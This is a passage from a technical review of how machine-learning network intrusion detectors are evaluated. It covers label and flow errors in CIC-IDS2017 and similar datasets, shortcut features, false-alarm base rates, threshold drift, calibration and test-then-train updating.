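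Cantone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that included a model trained on both networks. Detectors trained only on UNSW-NB15 had an average F1 of 0.879 on BoT-IoT, a dataset of attacks on connected devices, but those trained only on BoT-IoT averaged 0.094 on UNSW-NB15. Training on both gave 0.956. The features were therefore good enough for both networks, and the low score came from gaps in the BoT-IoT training data. But the combined model may have learned a separate rule for each network, so its success does not prove that one rule works on both. The 0.879 is not strong evidence of transfer either, because BoT-IoT consists almost entirely of attack flows and a detector that flagged everything would score higher.

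Existing datasets cannot fully separate these causes, because nobody has run the same attacks with the same settings on several networks and processed all the traffic the same way. The grid would require nine such attack recordings, plus separate runs for the ceiling model. Staged attacks are short, so the hardest part would probably be getting access to three realistic networks with their own benign traffic.

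## Dataset faults and shortcuts that distort the tests

Faults in a dataset can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to attack detection. Near-copies of the test flows in the training data inflate the score, while wrong test labels can lower it, which a researcher may mistake for a failure to generalise. The best-documented faults are in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

### Connections cut into the wrong flows

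Under TCP, each side sends a FIN packet when it has finished sending, and the connection closes only after both sides have done so. The version of CICFlowMeter used to create CIC-IDS2017 ended a flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually an acknowledgement and the other side's FIN, became a second flow with the same label. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that these extra flows make up 25.9% of the dataset. Fixing the flow construction reduced the number of FTP password-guessing flows from 7,934 to 3,984.

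A leftover flow contains no attack activity, but a classifier can still learn to recognise it because attack tools differ in how they end their connections. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest that distinguished the leftover flows of different attacks mainly by four features, including header length and initial TCP window size. Each leftover flow it recognised counted as a detected attack.

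Some flows also have their source and destination reversed. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2023) reports that some packets were recorded twice or in the wrong order. If a server's reply appears before the request, CICFlowMeter treats the server as the sender and swaps all the forward and backward features. A labelling script that identifies attacks by the attacker's address in the source column then labels the attack benign.

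### Labels taken from a timetable

CIC-IDS2017 labels every connection between an attacker and a victim during an attack as malicious, even if the connection failed. Engelen and colleagues found that two out of three botnet connections were rejected, and that most web password-guessing flows carried no data from the attacker. They relabelled such flows "attempted" and counted them as benign when they retrained the random forest.

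| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SlowHTTPTest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after, because these classes make up a tiny part of the data. The paper lists 447,362 attempted flows, but that number equals the drop in benign flows from the earlier repair. Only 9,103 flows moved from the attack classes to the new label.

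The low botnet score on the original data came largely from the labels. The forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by its RST packets, which abort or refuse a connection, so it was detecting rejected connections. The corrected score has a similar weakness, because once the rejected connections were labelled benign, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of botnet traffic. An operator might also disagree with the new labels, since a computer that tries and fails to reach a botnet's server is still infected.

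In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including in how the attacks were run. They published corrected data with the labelling code. FKIE-CAD notes on its *CSE-CIC-IDS2018* page that the original labelling logic is not transparently documented, which makes the labels hard to check.

In *Fixes for labelling scripts* (2023), Lanvin reported that the corrected scripts dropped every flow with an empty value before labelling. Features that measure the gaps between packets are legitimately empty when a flow has only one packet, so almost half of the port-scan flows went unlabelled. Engelen then changed CICFlowMeter to correct the direction of reversed connections, but Lanvin objected that some port scans begin with a reply packet.

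*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) adds two more versions of CIC-IDS2017, built with a different flow-extraction program. Two papers that use "corrected" data may therefore have tested different flows.

### Copies on both sides of a split

Suppose the same flow occurs k times in a dataset and a researcher makes an 80/20 random split. The probability that a copy in the test part has at least one identical flow in training is

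1 − 0.2^(k−1)

This is 80% for a flow that occurs twice and 96% for one that occurs three times. A model can classify such flows correctly from memory.

Some duplicate flows come from attack tools that repeat the same action, and others from processing mistakes. In the instructions for their code, Liu and colleagues tell users of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to delete one file from the folder for 2 March 2018, because that file contains traffic from the previous day and creates duplicates.

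Removing exact duplicates leaves near-duplicates, such as two flows from the same attack session that differ by a millisecond. To keep these from being split between the training and test sets, a researcher has to assign each session entirely to one set. If an attack ran only once and its session is in the test set, the detector has no training examples of it, so the result measures detection of an unseen attack.

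Splits that share no record identifiers can still overlap in content, because two records with different identifiers can contain the same traffic. McCleary (2026) combined seven public datasets into one benchmark in *Time-Robust Evaluation for Multi-Dataset Intrusion Detection Reveals Temporal Shortcuts and Strong Baselines*, a master's thesis at Louisiana State University. The audited splits shared no identifiers, but broader group keys appeared on both sides of the sampled splits.

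The choice of split can greatly change the score. *Feature Selection Versus Feature Extraction* compares three evaluation protocols on ToN-IoT. Across 100 configurations, the Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.638 to 0.196 depending on the protocol, and the best classifier also changed.

### One tool with fixed settings

In the University of Edinburgh thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) examined the packets and features of more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets. Flood describes six "bad design smells", signs that a dataset may be unsuitable for a given test.

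| Smell | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 request the same web page |
| Highly dependent features | Time-to-live values in UNSW-NB15 differ between attacks and benign traffic |
| Unclear ground truth | ToN-IoT labels ordinary background DNS requests as attacks |
| Wrong labels | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of its infiltration attack benign |
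| Traffic collapse | FTP password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 targets a closed port |
| Artificial diversity | Over 15% of TCP packets in CIC-IDS2017 are retransmissions, compared with at most about 3% in ordinary traffic |

Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 requests the same page, so about 97% of the server's replies to them are within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that does not occur in the benign traffic. LUCID, a neural network that uses ten features from each of a flow's first ten packets, had an F1 of 0.997 on this data. Flood matched that score with a random forest and three features: total TCP size, total packet size and duration. The test therefore can't show whether LUCID's extra complexity helps.

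The closed port probably explains the odd transfer results for FTP password guessing. If the server refuses every connection, no password is ever tried and almost every flow looks the same, which would also explain why so few distinct flows remained after cleaning. A model trained on refused connections has no examples of actual guessing, so its failure on the 2017 attack is unsurprising.

Label problems may also have affected the tests with unseen attack families. Flood found that the Fuzzers class in UNSW-NB15 contains routing traffic that is statistically identical to benign routing traffic, so some of the Fuzzers flows that detectors missed may have contained nothing to detect.

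Researchers rarely look for such problems. Flood reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences, and found that almost all used mislabelled or unclear data. Very few showed any sign that someone had examined the packets.

One remedy is to run the attack again with varied settings. Flood did this with a denial-of-service attack, using 60 combinations of attacker bandwidth and web page size. In the most uniform cluster, 98% of sampled pairs of flows were nearly identical in the original Hulk class, compared with 62% in the new traffic.

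### How a shortcut reaches 99%

A detector can score highly by learning which computer sent the traffic. Windows usually starts the time-to-live counter at 128 and Linux at 64. Suppose a test network has 5,000 benign flows, 99% from Windows computers, and 5,000 attack flows, 99% from a Linux machine. The rule "attack if the time-to-live is below 100" classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 flows correctly. A random split into training and test sets gives about the same 99%, because the same machines appear in both sets.

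Suppose someone then repeats the attack from a Windows machine. Every attack flow now has a time-to-live above 100, so the detection rate drops to 0% and accuracy to 49.5%. The attack's packet sizes, rate and timing are the same, but the result looks like poor robustness to drift or to a new variant. A detector trained without the time-to-live might have scored 95% on both recordings.

The first detector would miss the attack in practice, but its failure isn't evidence that the attack changed or that the other features were inadequate.

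Flood found that the time-to-live and protocol features alone separate attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy, apparently because the attacked machines ran different operating systems from those receiving benign traffic. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial window size alone identifies traffic from the denial-of-service tool Hulk almost perfectly. The same test identified no Hulk flows in CIC-IDS2017, so a detector that relied on this feature would fail to transfer between the two datasets, even though both recorded the same tool.

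Addresses, source ports and timestamps can reveal the label even more directly. The only Slowloris session in CIC-IDS2017 was so short that its timestamps almost identify it. Engelen and colleagues recommend removing these columns before training. They consider removing the destination port debatable, since it also indicates which service is under attack.

Flood tested how timestamps affect CADE, a method for recognising samples unlike its training data. In each test, CADE trained on benign traffic and two attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and a third attack appeared only in testing. The table shows F1 scores.

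| New attack | Original data, with timestamp | Original data, without | Corrected data, with timestamp | Corrected data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Flood writes that performance was severely degraded in every setup except the original, but the table shows this only for SSH password guessing. For infiltration, removing the timestamp from the original data made performance collapse, and correcting the data restored it. The timestamp shortcut had hidden the effect of the faulty data, so a researcher who removed it without correcting the data would have concluded that CADE could not recognise infiltration.

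When researchers pool several datasets, a record's date reveals which dataset it came from and therefore which attacks it could contain. McCleary removed this information by rebasing and shifting timestamps and masking other signs of the recording schedule. Macro-F1 then fell by 0.31 to 0.48 for the neural networks that process sequences, and their ranking changed. The best of them, Mamba, scored 0.594, while XGBoost scored 0.761. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and Mamba's varied widely (±0.102). The models also ranked differently on individual datasets, so XGBoost's lead applies to the pooled benchmark and not to every computer network.

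Time is not always a shortcut. Flood points out that timestamps can be a reasonable feature in UGR16, where traffic follows recurring patterns.

### Measuring diversity and extending the test

Counting flows is a poor way to judge how much a test covers, because a million copies add nothing. The Vendi Score estimates the number of effectively different flows. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of n flows, with 1 for identical flows and 0 for completely different ones, and divides the table by n. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of the result, the score is

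V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Four identical flows score 1, four completely different flows score 4, and two pairs of identical flows score 2.

Nougnanke, Blanc and Robert (2026), in *How Dataset Diversity Affects Generalization in ML-Based NIDS*, distinguish diversity within a class, diversity between classes, and the shift between domains, using metrics such as the Vendi Score and Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure them. They ran sixty experiments on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, controlling the diversity of the training and test data, and concluded that sampling for diversity makes evaluation more reliable. However, sampling from one dataset can't add attack tools or settings that the dataset doesn't contain.

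Anser, François and colleagues (2025), in *TATA*, measure a test set against its training set and then generate traffic to fill the gaps. A neural network first maps flows to a space in which training flows with the same label form clusters. They then compute three scores for the test flows:

- Diversity is the Vendi Score within each cluster, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged.
- Proximity measures how much closer test flows are than training flows to the nearest cluster with a different label.
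- Scarcity, despite its name, measures how evenly the test flows are spread among those neighbouring clusters.

Anser and colleagues used a program, trained by trial and error on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, to choose network conditions, such as delay and packet loss, that would raise these scores. With it, they added only benign SSH sessions to a CIC-IDS2017 test set, yet the macro-F1 of three detectors fell by nearly 30 points. When the program optimized only proximity and scarcity, most of the damage to a random forest came from false alarms, which cut its precision from 0.91 to 0.46, while its recall fell from 0.93 to 0.86.

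Sessions with randomly chosen conditions on the same two computers had almost no effect, so an unfamiliar test network can't be the whole explanation. But the conditions were harsh, with 5% to 10% packet loss and up to 10% corrupted packets, and Flood would probably count some of this variation as artificial diversity. The drop shows that the detectors mishandle badly disrupted SSH traffic, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle ordinary benign traffic.

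A test set may also be difficult because it is faulty. Anser and colleagues applied their scores to a dozen network datasets, and proximity was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. It reached about 0.5 for the uncorrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, because mislabelled flows lie close to flows with a different label.

### Dates and columns that create a false collapse

Misread dates can put the days in a time split in the wrong order. For example, a file for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 might store the last day, 2 March, as 02/03/2018. A program that expects the month first would read this as 3 February, and would read 1 March as 3 January. A lenient program may still read the first day, 14/02/2018, correctly because there is no fourteenth month. The last two days then move to the front of the dataset, so the detector trains on later traffic and is tested on earlier traffic. If the split ignores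 attack classes, the wrong order also changes which classes are missing from training, so detection may collapse for reasons unrelated to drift.

Mismatched feature names can cause a similar failure between datasets. If one file calls a column "Flow Duration" and the other "flow_duration", a program may treat the second as missing and fill it with zeros. Every flow on the new network then appears to have zero duration. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019 carry this risk because they name many of the same features differently.

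### Checks that expose the faults

| Check | Procedure | Fault it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling | Shuffle all labels before preprocessing and repeat the experiment; the score should fall to chance | A copy of the label among the features | Duplicates and shortcuts |
| Removing duplicates | Delete repeated feature vectors, count what remains in each class and test again | Copies on both sides of the split | Near-copies |
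| Grouping by session | Keep all flows from one attack run on the same side | Leakage within a session | Tools and machines shared by several sessions |
| One-feature baseline | Train a small model on each feature alone | Time-to-live, port or timestamp shortcuts | Shortcuts that combine features |
| Inspecting the model | Rank the features it relies on, then remove or alter the top ones | Reliance on features unrelated to the attack | Other features that carry the same information |
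| Inspecting errors | Look up misclassified flows in the packet recording | Wrong labels and badly cut flows | Wrong labels that the model has learned |
| Checking alignment | Compare attack counts per day with the timetable, and typical feature values between datasets | Misread dates and mismatched columns | Errors in the timetable itself |

A high score from a single feature justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the dataset is faulty. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Flood's one-feature baseline had an F1 of at least 0.99 for 10 of the 14 attack classes. Long gaps between packets are a legitimate sign of Slowloris because the attack depends on them, whereas the initial window size has no clear connection to Hulk. Testing the feature on another recording of the same attack helps distinguish a legitimate sign from a dataset fault.

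Flood searched for wrong labels without opening every recording by comparing each attack flow with its four nearest neighbours in feature space and counting how often most of those neighbours had a different label. This happened for 81% of infiltration flows in CIC-IDS2017 and 65% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Correctly labelled attacks that closely imitate normal traffic would also produce a high figure, so someone still has to examine a sample of the packets.

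## False alarms, thresholds and calibration after a shift

Most robustness tests report a score, but operators must investigate individual alarms. After a shift, the number of alarms and the share that are real depend on the alarm threshold and how rare attacks are.

### A day of alarms

Suppose a network produces one million flows a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. The first row of the table shows a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. In the other rows, new attacks lower the detection rate, new benign traffic raises the false-positive rate, or both happen.

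| | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 | 9.0% |
| New attacks | 23% | 1% | 230 | 9,990 | 10,220 | 2.3% |
| New benign traffic | 99% | 1.6% | 990 | 15,984 | 16,974 | 5.8% |
| Both | 23% | 1.6% | 230 | 15,984 | 16,214 | 1.4% |

Both changes are realistic. Zaro's FT-Transformer detected an average of 23% of attack flows from unseen families, and false-positive rates in the same study rose as high as 1.6% on later benign traffic.

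When only the attacks change, the detector misses 770 of the 1,000 attack flows, but the number of alarms falls by only 7%, a drop that ordinary day-to-day variation in traffic could easily hide. When both change, the operator gets 48% more alarms, even though the detector now misses most attacks.

Axelsson (1999) brought this base-rate problem to the field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumes a small installation with one million log records a day and two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001% for two thirds of alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%, so Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting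 factor for a detector. Axelsson also assumed that staff would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Not all the others were mistakes, since 27% were failed attack attempts and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason.

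The same false-positive rate can produce different workloads. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers a detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds, so a 1% rate produces about 29 false alarms a day. On the network above, the same rate produces nearly 10,000 a day. Even if analysts group alarms by source, they have to find the real groups among the false ones.

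### Why a fixed threshold moves off target

A threshold that 1% of past benign flows exceed will only keep the false-positive rate at 1% if future benign traffic gets similar scores.

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at its 99th percentile. If all benign scores rise by 0.18 standard deviations, the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 1.6%. If they rise by a full standard deviation, it reaches 9%. With a stricter threshold, the rate grows by a larger factor. The same rise of one standard deviation would increase a rate of 0.1% eighteenfold, to 1.8%.

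Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection*, measured how harmless connection changes affect false alarms in encrypted industrial traffic over a private 5G network. They trained four supervised models and set each threshold on validation data, with the false-positive rate limited to 5%. They then recorded attack-free traffic while devices reconnected to the network or briefly lost their connection. False-positive rates rose for all four models, from 3.5–4.9% to 8.0–9.2%. The recordings contained two such events every ten minutes, and a network with fewer interruptions would have a smaller increase.

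Scores can also shift downward, so that attacks fall below the threshold with no rise in false alarms to warn the operator. A threshold calculated from scores before the shift cannot account for it. Scores shifted downward in the test by Bouke and colleagues on Friday's CIC-IDS2017 traffic. They replaced the default threshold of 0.5 with 0.705, a value calculated from the training scores to balance detection against false alarms, and LightGBM still detected only 8% of attack flows.

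A sudden rise in false alarms can also come from how the test data are ordered and labelled rather than from drift. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tested a recurrent network on a different day of CIC-DDoS2019 from the one it was trained on. With a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the network flagged 45% of benign windows. Each window contained several consecutive records but took its label from the last one. One large file was in random order, so its "benign" windows consisted mostly of attack records. The paper therefore attributes the result mainly to this file rather than to a change between the two days.

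### Recalibration and retraining at a water plant

If only the threshold is wrong, an operator can reset it using recent benign traffic. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, tested this on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. Their anomaly detector learned normal behaviour from 2015 data and raised an alarm when its anomaly score rose by more than a threshold from one ten-second window to the next. They set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.001, or about one false alarm every three hours.

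On the plant's sensor data from 2017, the false-alarm rate was already about 0.01, or three to four an hour. Koistinen and colleagues recalculated the 2015 model's threshold on the 2017 data. This kept false alarms at the target rate in 2019, but the model no longer detected attacks effectively. They interpret this as indirect evidence that the plant's configuration had changed and recommend retraining as the most reliable remedy.

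Their own results give only weak support for that recommendation. A model retrained on the 2017 data also kept false alarms low in 2019 while failing to detect attacks effectively. Recalibrated and retrained models that used features from network traffic and message contents caught only two of six attacks. The 2019 recordings are only about four hours each, so these results are a rough guide at best. They do show that a stable false-positive rate is not evidence that a detector still works.

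The study also shows that F1 can be a poor measure of how many attacks a detector catches. On the 2015 sensor data, the threshold with the best F1 scored 0.77 and caught 15 of 41 attacks. The threshold based on sudden jumps caught 20, with a quarter of the false-positive rate, but its F1 was only 0.03 because F1 counted every ten-second window and this method often raised just one alarm at the start of an attack. One long attack also made up over 40% of the attack windows, so a simple autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.72 while catching only five attacks.

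### When the share of attacks changes

Precision and F1 can change even if the detector and the traffic within each class stay the same. If π is the share of flows that are attacks, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

Precision = TPR·π / [TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)]

F1 = 2·TPR·π / [TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π) + π]

The table applies these formulas to a detector that always catches 90% of attack flows and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. The shares of 2.1% and 86.3% come from 2017 and 2023 in the MAWIFlow data that Jardim Neto and Marcondes used.

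| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 2.1% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 86.3% | 99.8% | 0.95 | 0.74 |

A curve of F1 over the years therefore reflects changes in both the detector and the share of attacks, and changes in the share of attacks can completely hide changes in the detector. Suppose that by 2023 this detector had become much worse, with a detection rate of 65% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Its F1 would be 0.78, slightly higher than its 0.76 in 2017.

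*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not depend on the share of attacks. Reporting the two separately therefore solves most of this problem. The detection rate still depends on the mix of attacks, and the overall rate rises if easily detected floods become more common, so researchers should report it for each attack family. For a single score, they can calculate F1 at the same assumed attack share for every year. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends adjusting precision and F1 to the share expected in real use.

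*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* estimates precision at different attack rates for a detector that missed 0.08% of attack windows on CIC-DDoS2019. Precision would be 90% if attacks made up 5% of traffic, 62% at 1% and 14% at 0.1%. At 340 decisions a second, the detector would raise about 7,400 false alarms an hour. A threshold ten times stricter reduced this to 313 and raised the share of missed attacks only to 0.11%. Other attacks are much harder to catch at a strict threshold, as Guo and colleagues found with Hulk.

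*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for AUROC, which also does not depend on the share of attacks. But AUROC cannot replace the other two rates, because Zaro's XGBoost ranked unseen port scans well but still missed most of them.

### Calibration

Analysts may also use a detector's score as a probability, for instance to decide which alarms to investigate first. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often attacks occur, so that about 80% of the flows with a score of 0.8 are attacks. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. In its usual form, it sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence in the class it chose:

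ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose half the predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but 80% of them are correct, and the other half have an average confidence of 0.70 and 70% of them are correct. ECE is then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

A detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. If 0.1% of flows are attacks, a model that gives every flow an attack probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell attacks from benign traffic.

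Prior shift, a change in the proportion of flows that are attacks, can ruin calibration on its own. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attack and benign flows correctly gives a certain kind of flow a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. On a network where attacks make up 0.1% of flows, the odds are 999 times lower, so the correct probability is about 0.9%.

Alalawi tested the calibration of logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. On held-out flows from the training files of NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.03. On the official NSL-KDD test set, which contains new attack types, ECE was between 0.170 and 0.209. The models labelled many attacks benign with high confidence, and XGBoost recognised only 8% of remote-to-local attacks. On the official UNSW-NB15 test set, which has the same attack families as the training set, ECE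 was between 0.025 and 0.068.

Recalibrating with more data from the training distribution left XGBoost's expected calibration error (ECE) on NSL-KDD almost unchanged and raised the random forest's from 0.170 to 0.205. Recalibrating with a labelled quarter of the new test set, about 5,600 flows, cut XGBoost's ECE from 0.206 to 0.042 and raised its recall on remote-to-local attacks from 8% to 55%. It also raised the share of benign flows labelled as attacks from about 3% to 5%.

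Just 100 labelled flows reduced ECE to 0.047, but this result is probably too optimistic for a real network. Alalawi chose each sample to match the class proportions of the test set, so 57 of the 100 flows were attacks. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 100 flows has a 90% chance of containing none.

Alalawi also calculated a weighted error on NSL-KDD, counting a missed attack as ten false alarms. The best threshold for a calibrated detector is then 1/11. Using that threshold on XGBoost's uncalibrated scores gave an average weighted error of 1.65 per flow. Flagging every flow would have given only about 0.43, since 43% of the flows were benign. Recalibration reduced the weighted error to 0.13, but so did keeping the old scores and choosing a new threshold on the same labelled flows. Most of the reduction therefore came from moving the threshold.

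Neither remedy can do much if the detector ranks attacks below benign flows. Detection suffered most when Alalawi left the Fuzzers family out of training, and Fuzzers flows got an average benign probability of 0.59. Their detection rate fell from 40% to 34% after recalibration with labelled Fuzzers flows. Recalibration also corrected the confidence scores but not the ranking on the twelve-attack day of CIC-DDoS2019.

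### Failures hidden by an average

A score for a whole test can hide a complete failure during the attacks. Rasheed and Alobaedy (2026), in *Behavioral instability in anomaly-based intrusion detection systems under concept drift*, tracked three anomaly detectors over time on three datasets and found that drift did not consistently reduce performance. Some detectors stopped detecting attacks, some became oversensitive, and others stayed fairly stable, while overall scores such as F1 could still look fine. On Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of attacks on industrial devices, an Isolation Forest detected almost nothing, while a Gaussian mixture model and an autoencoder were nearly perfect in the periods that contained attacks.

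The near-perfect results may be largely due to the dataset. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* found that 99.8% of the test records in its version of Edge-IIoTset also occurred in the training data. The Isolation Forest's failure is still a good reason to report detection separately for each period that contains attacks.

### The numbers a robustness claim needs

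A claim that a detector is robust should report at least the following, both before and after the shift:

- The detection rate for each attack family or variant, and for each period with attacks, at a threshold fixed before the test.
- The false-positive rate at the same threshold, measured on benign traffic from the same period as the attacks.
- AUROC for the same flows, because a high AUROC with a low detection rate suggests that a new threshold could help.
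- The number of decisions per day and the expected share of attacks, from which a reader can calculate daily false alarms, precision and F1.
- The range of each result over repeated training runs, and the number of separate attack sessions behind it.

If analysts will use the scores as probabilities, the claim also needs the calibration error for each class.

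## Testing detectors that are updated after deployment

An operator who notices a drop in performance can retrain the detector or adjust its threshold. A test then has to cover the whole updating procedure, including how many labels it uses and when they arrive.

### The update loop

Most updating systems repeat four steps:

1. Monitor recent traffic for drift, using statistics such as PSI or the detector's own errors.
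2. Choose some recent flows and have an analyst label them.
3. Train a new model on those flows, or adjust the old one.
4. Decide whether the new model should replace the old one.

Systems that retrain periodically can skip the drift alarm, and some methods replace the analyst's labels with the detector's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. Step 3 also involves choosing between a rolling and a cumulative training window.

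Much of the current work builds on three systems. CADE (2021) finds samples unlike the training data, INSOMNIA (2021) updates an intrusion detector with few labels, and OWAD (2023) adapts anomaly detectors when normal traffic shifts.

### Test-then-train evaluation

Researchers usually test these systems with a method called test-then-train. They divide the later traffic into consecutive windows and score the detector on each window before the system can use that window to look for drift and retrain. As Costa, De Paola and colleagues (2026) explain in *REFINE*, this ensures that a detector is never scored on flows it has already trained on.

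The order is realistic, but the tests often make unrealistic assumptions about when labels are available and what they cost. The simplest version provides the correct label of every flow at no cost, as soon as the detector has classified it. Suppose a new attack variant appears on day 1 and generates the same number of flows every day. The detector catches 20% of these flows until it has trained on one day of labelled examples, and 90% afterwards.

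| Labels for each day arrive | Day 1 | Days 2–8 | Days 9–14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same evening | 20% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| A week later | 20% | 20% | 90% | 50% |

If the attack stops after seven days, the averages are 80% and 20%, and the delayed update comes too late to catch anything. A drift alarm based on the detector's errors would also be a week late, because it needs the same labels.

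Labels are also scarce. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, cite a labelling capacity of 80 samples a day. If 0.1% of flows are attacks, an analyst would have to inspect about 1,000 random flows to find one. In simulations by Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, inspecting mainly flows that raised alerts reduced the number to between 125 and 200. However, this approach will mostly find attacks that the detector already catches.

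A realistic test sets a daily label budget and a labelling delay in advance, and gives the detector each label only once an analyst could have supplied it.

### Adapting without an analyst

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, from August 2025, extends OWAD's approach to a model trained on both normal and attack flows. After the initial training, it uses no analyst labels:

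1. An autoencoder learns to place normal flows close together and attacks far from them.
2. Each new flow gets a similarity to the average normal flow. Two bell curves, fitted to the similarities of normal and attack flows in training, determine which label is more likely.
3. A statistical test compares the resulting probabilities for old and new flows. A significant difference counts as a shift.
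4. The system selects a small set of old and new flows that reproduces the new distribution, and trains a copy of the model on them. A penalty keeps pairs of flows about as similar as they were in the old model, so that the copy forgets less.

The researchers trained the system on Kyoto traffic from 2007, adapted it with traffic from 2011 and tested it on traffic from 2011 to 2014. They also trained it on CIC-IDS2017 and adapted it to CIC-DDoS2019. The system's F1 was up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's and up to 7.42% higher than that of SSF, a method that stores representative flows.

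The CIC result is weak evidence. About 98% of the benign flows from 2019 are synthetic, mostly made by interpolating between real ones. The researchers apparently created them before separating the adaptation and test flows, so closely related flows could be in both sets. The features also included known shortcuts such as addresses and timestamps.

### Labelling a few flows and generating more

Gupta and colleagues have an analyst label a small number of new flows, chosen because they differ most from the old traffic. To choose them, they fit one statistical model to the old flows and another to the new ones. They score each new flow by its log-likelihood under the new model minus its log-likelihood under the old one, and select the flows with the highest scores. A generative model then produces synthetic flows for attack classes that make up less than 5% of the enlarged training set.

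The table shows F1 in percent. The last column is for a model trained on 70% of the new dataset, with all its labels.

| Training → test | Model | No update | 1% labelled, plus synthetic flows | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | MLP | 60.6 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | MLP | 58.3 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| UGR16, July → August | MLP | 68.8 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
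| UGR16, July → August | XGBoost | 74.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

Most of the gain in the first row came from the labelled flows, which alone raised F1 to 81.8.

Labelling one percent of the flows means labelling about 1,000, or nearly two weeks of work at 80 a day. The system chose these flows from the same pool as the test flows, so labelled and test flows could come from the same attack sessions, as in a random split. An operator, however, would have to use the labels on later traffic. Attacks also made up about three quarters of the 2018 sample, so they were far easier to find than on an ordinary network.

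The F1 score for FTP password guessing in the 2018 data rose from 0 to 0.71, but these attempts are near-identical refused connections, so a few labelled examples could cover most of them.

### DriftXpert on an enterprise network

DriftXpert, which Zha and colleagues published in September 2026, checks for drift without labels but needs labels to adapt to it. It groups the detector's internal representations of old flows into clusters. A flow counts as an outlier if its distance from the nearest cluster centre exceeds the average distance by a set number of standard deviations. The system signals drift when outliers are more common than in the old traffic. In one cluster of the enterprise data, the share of outliers rose about twentyfold, from 39 of 4,265 flows to 1,926 of 10,326.

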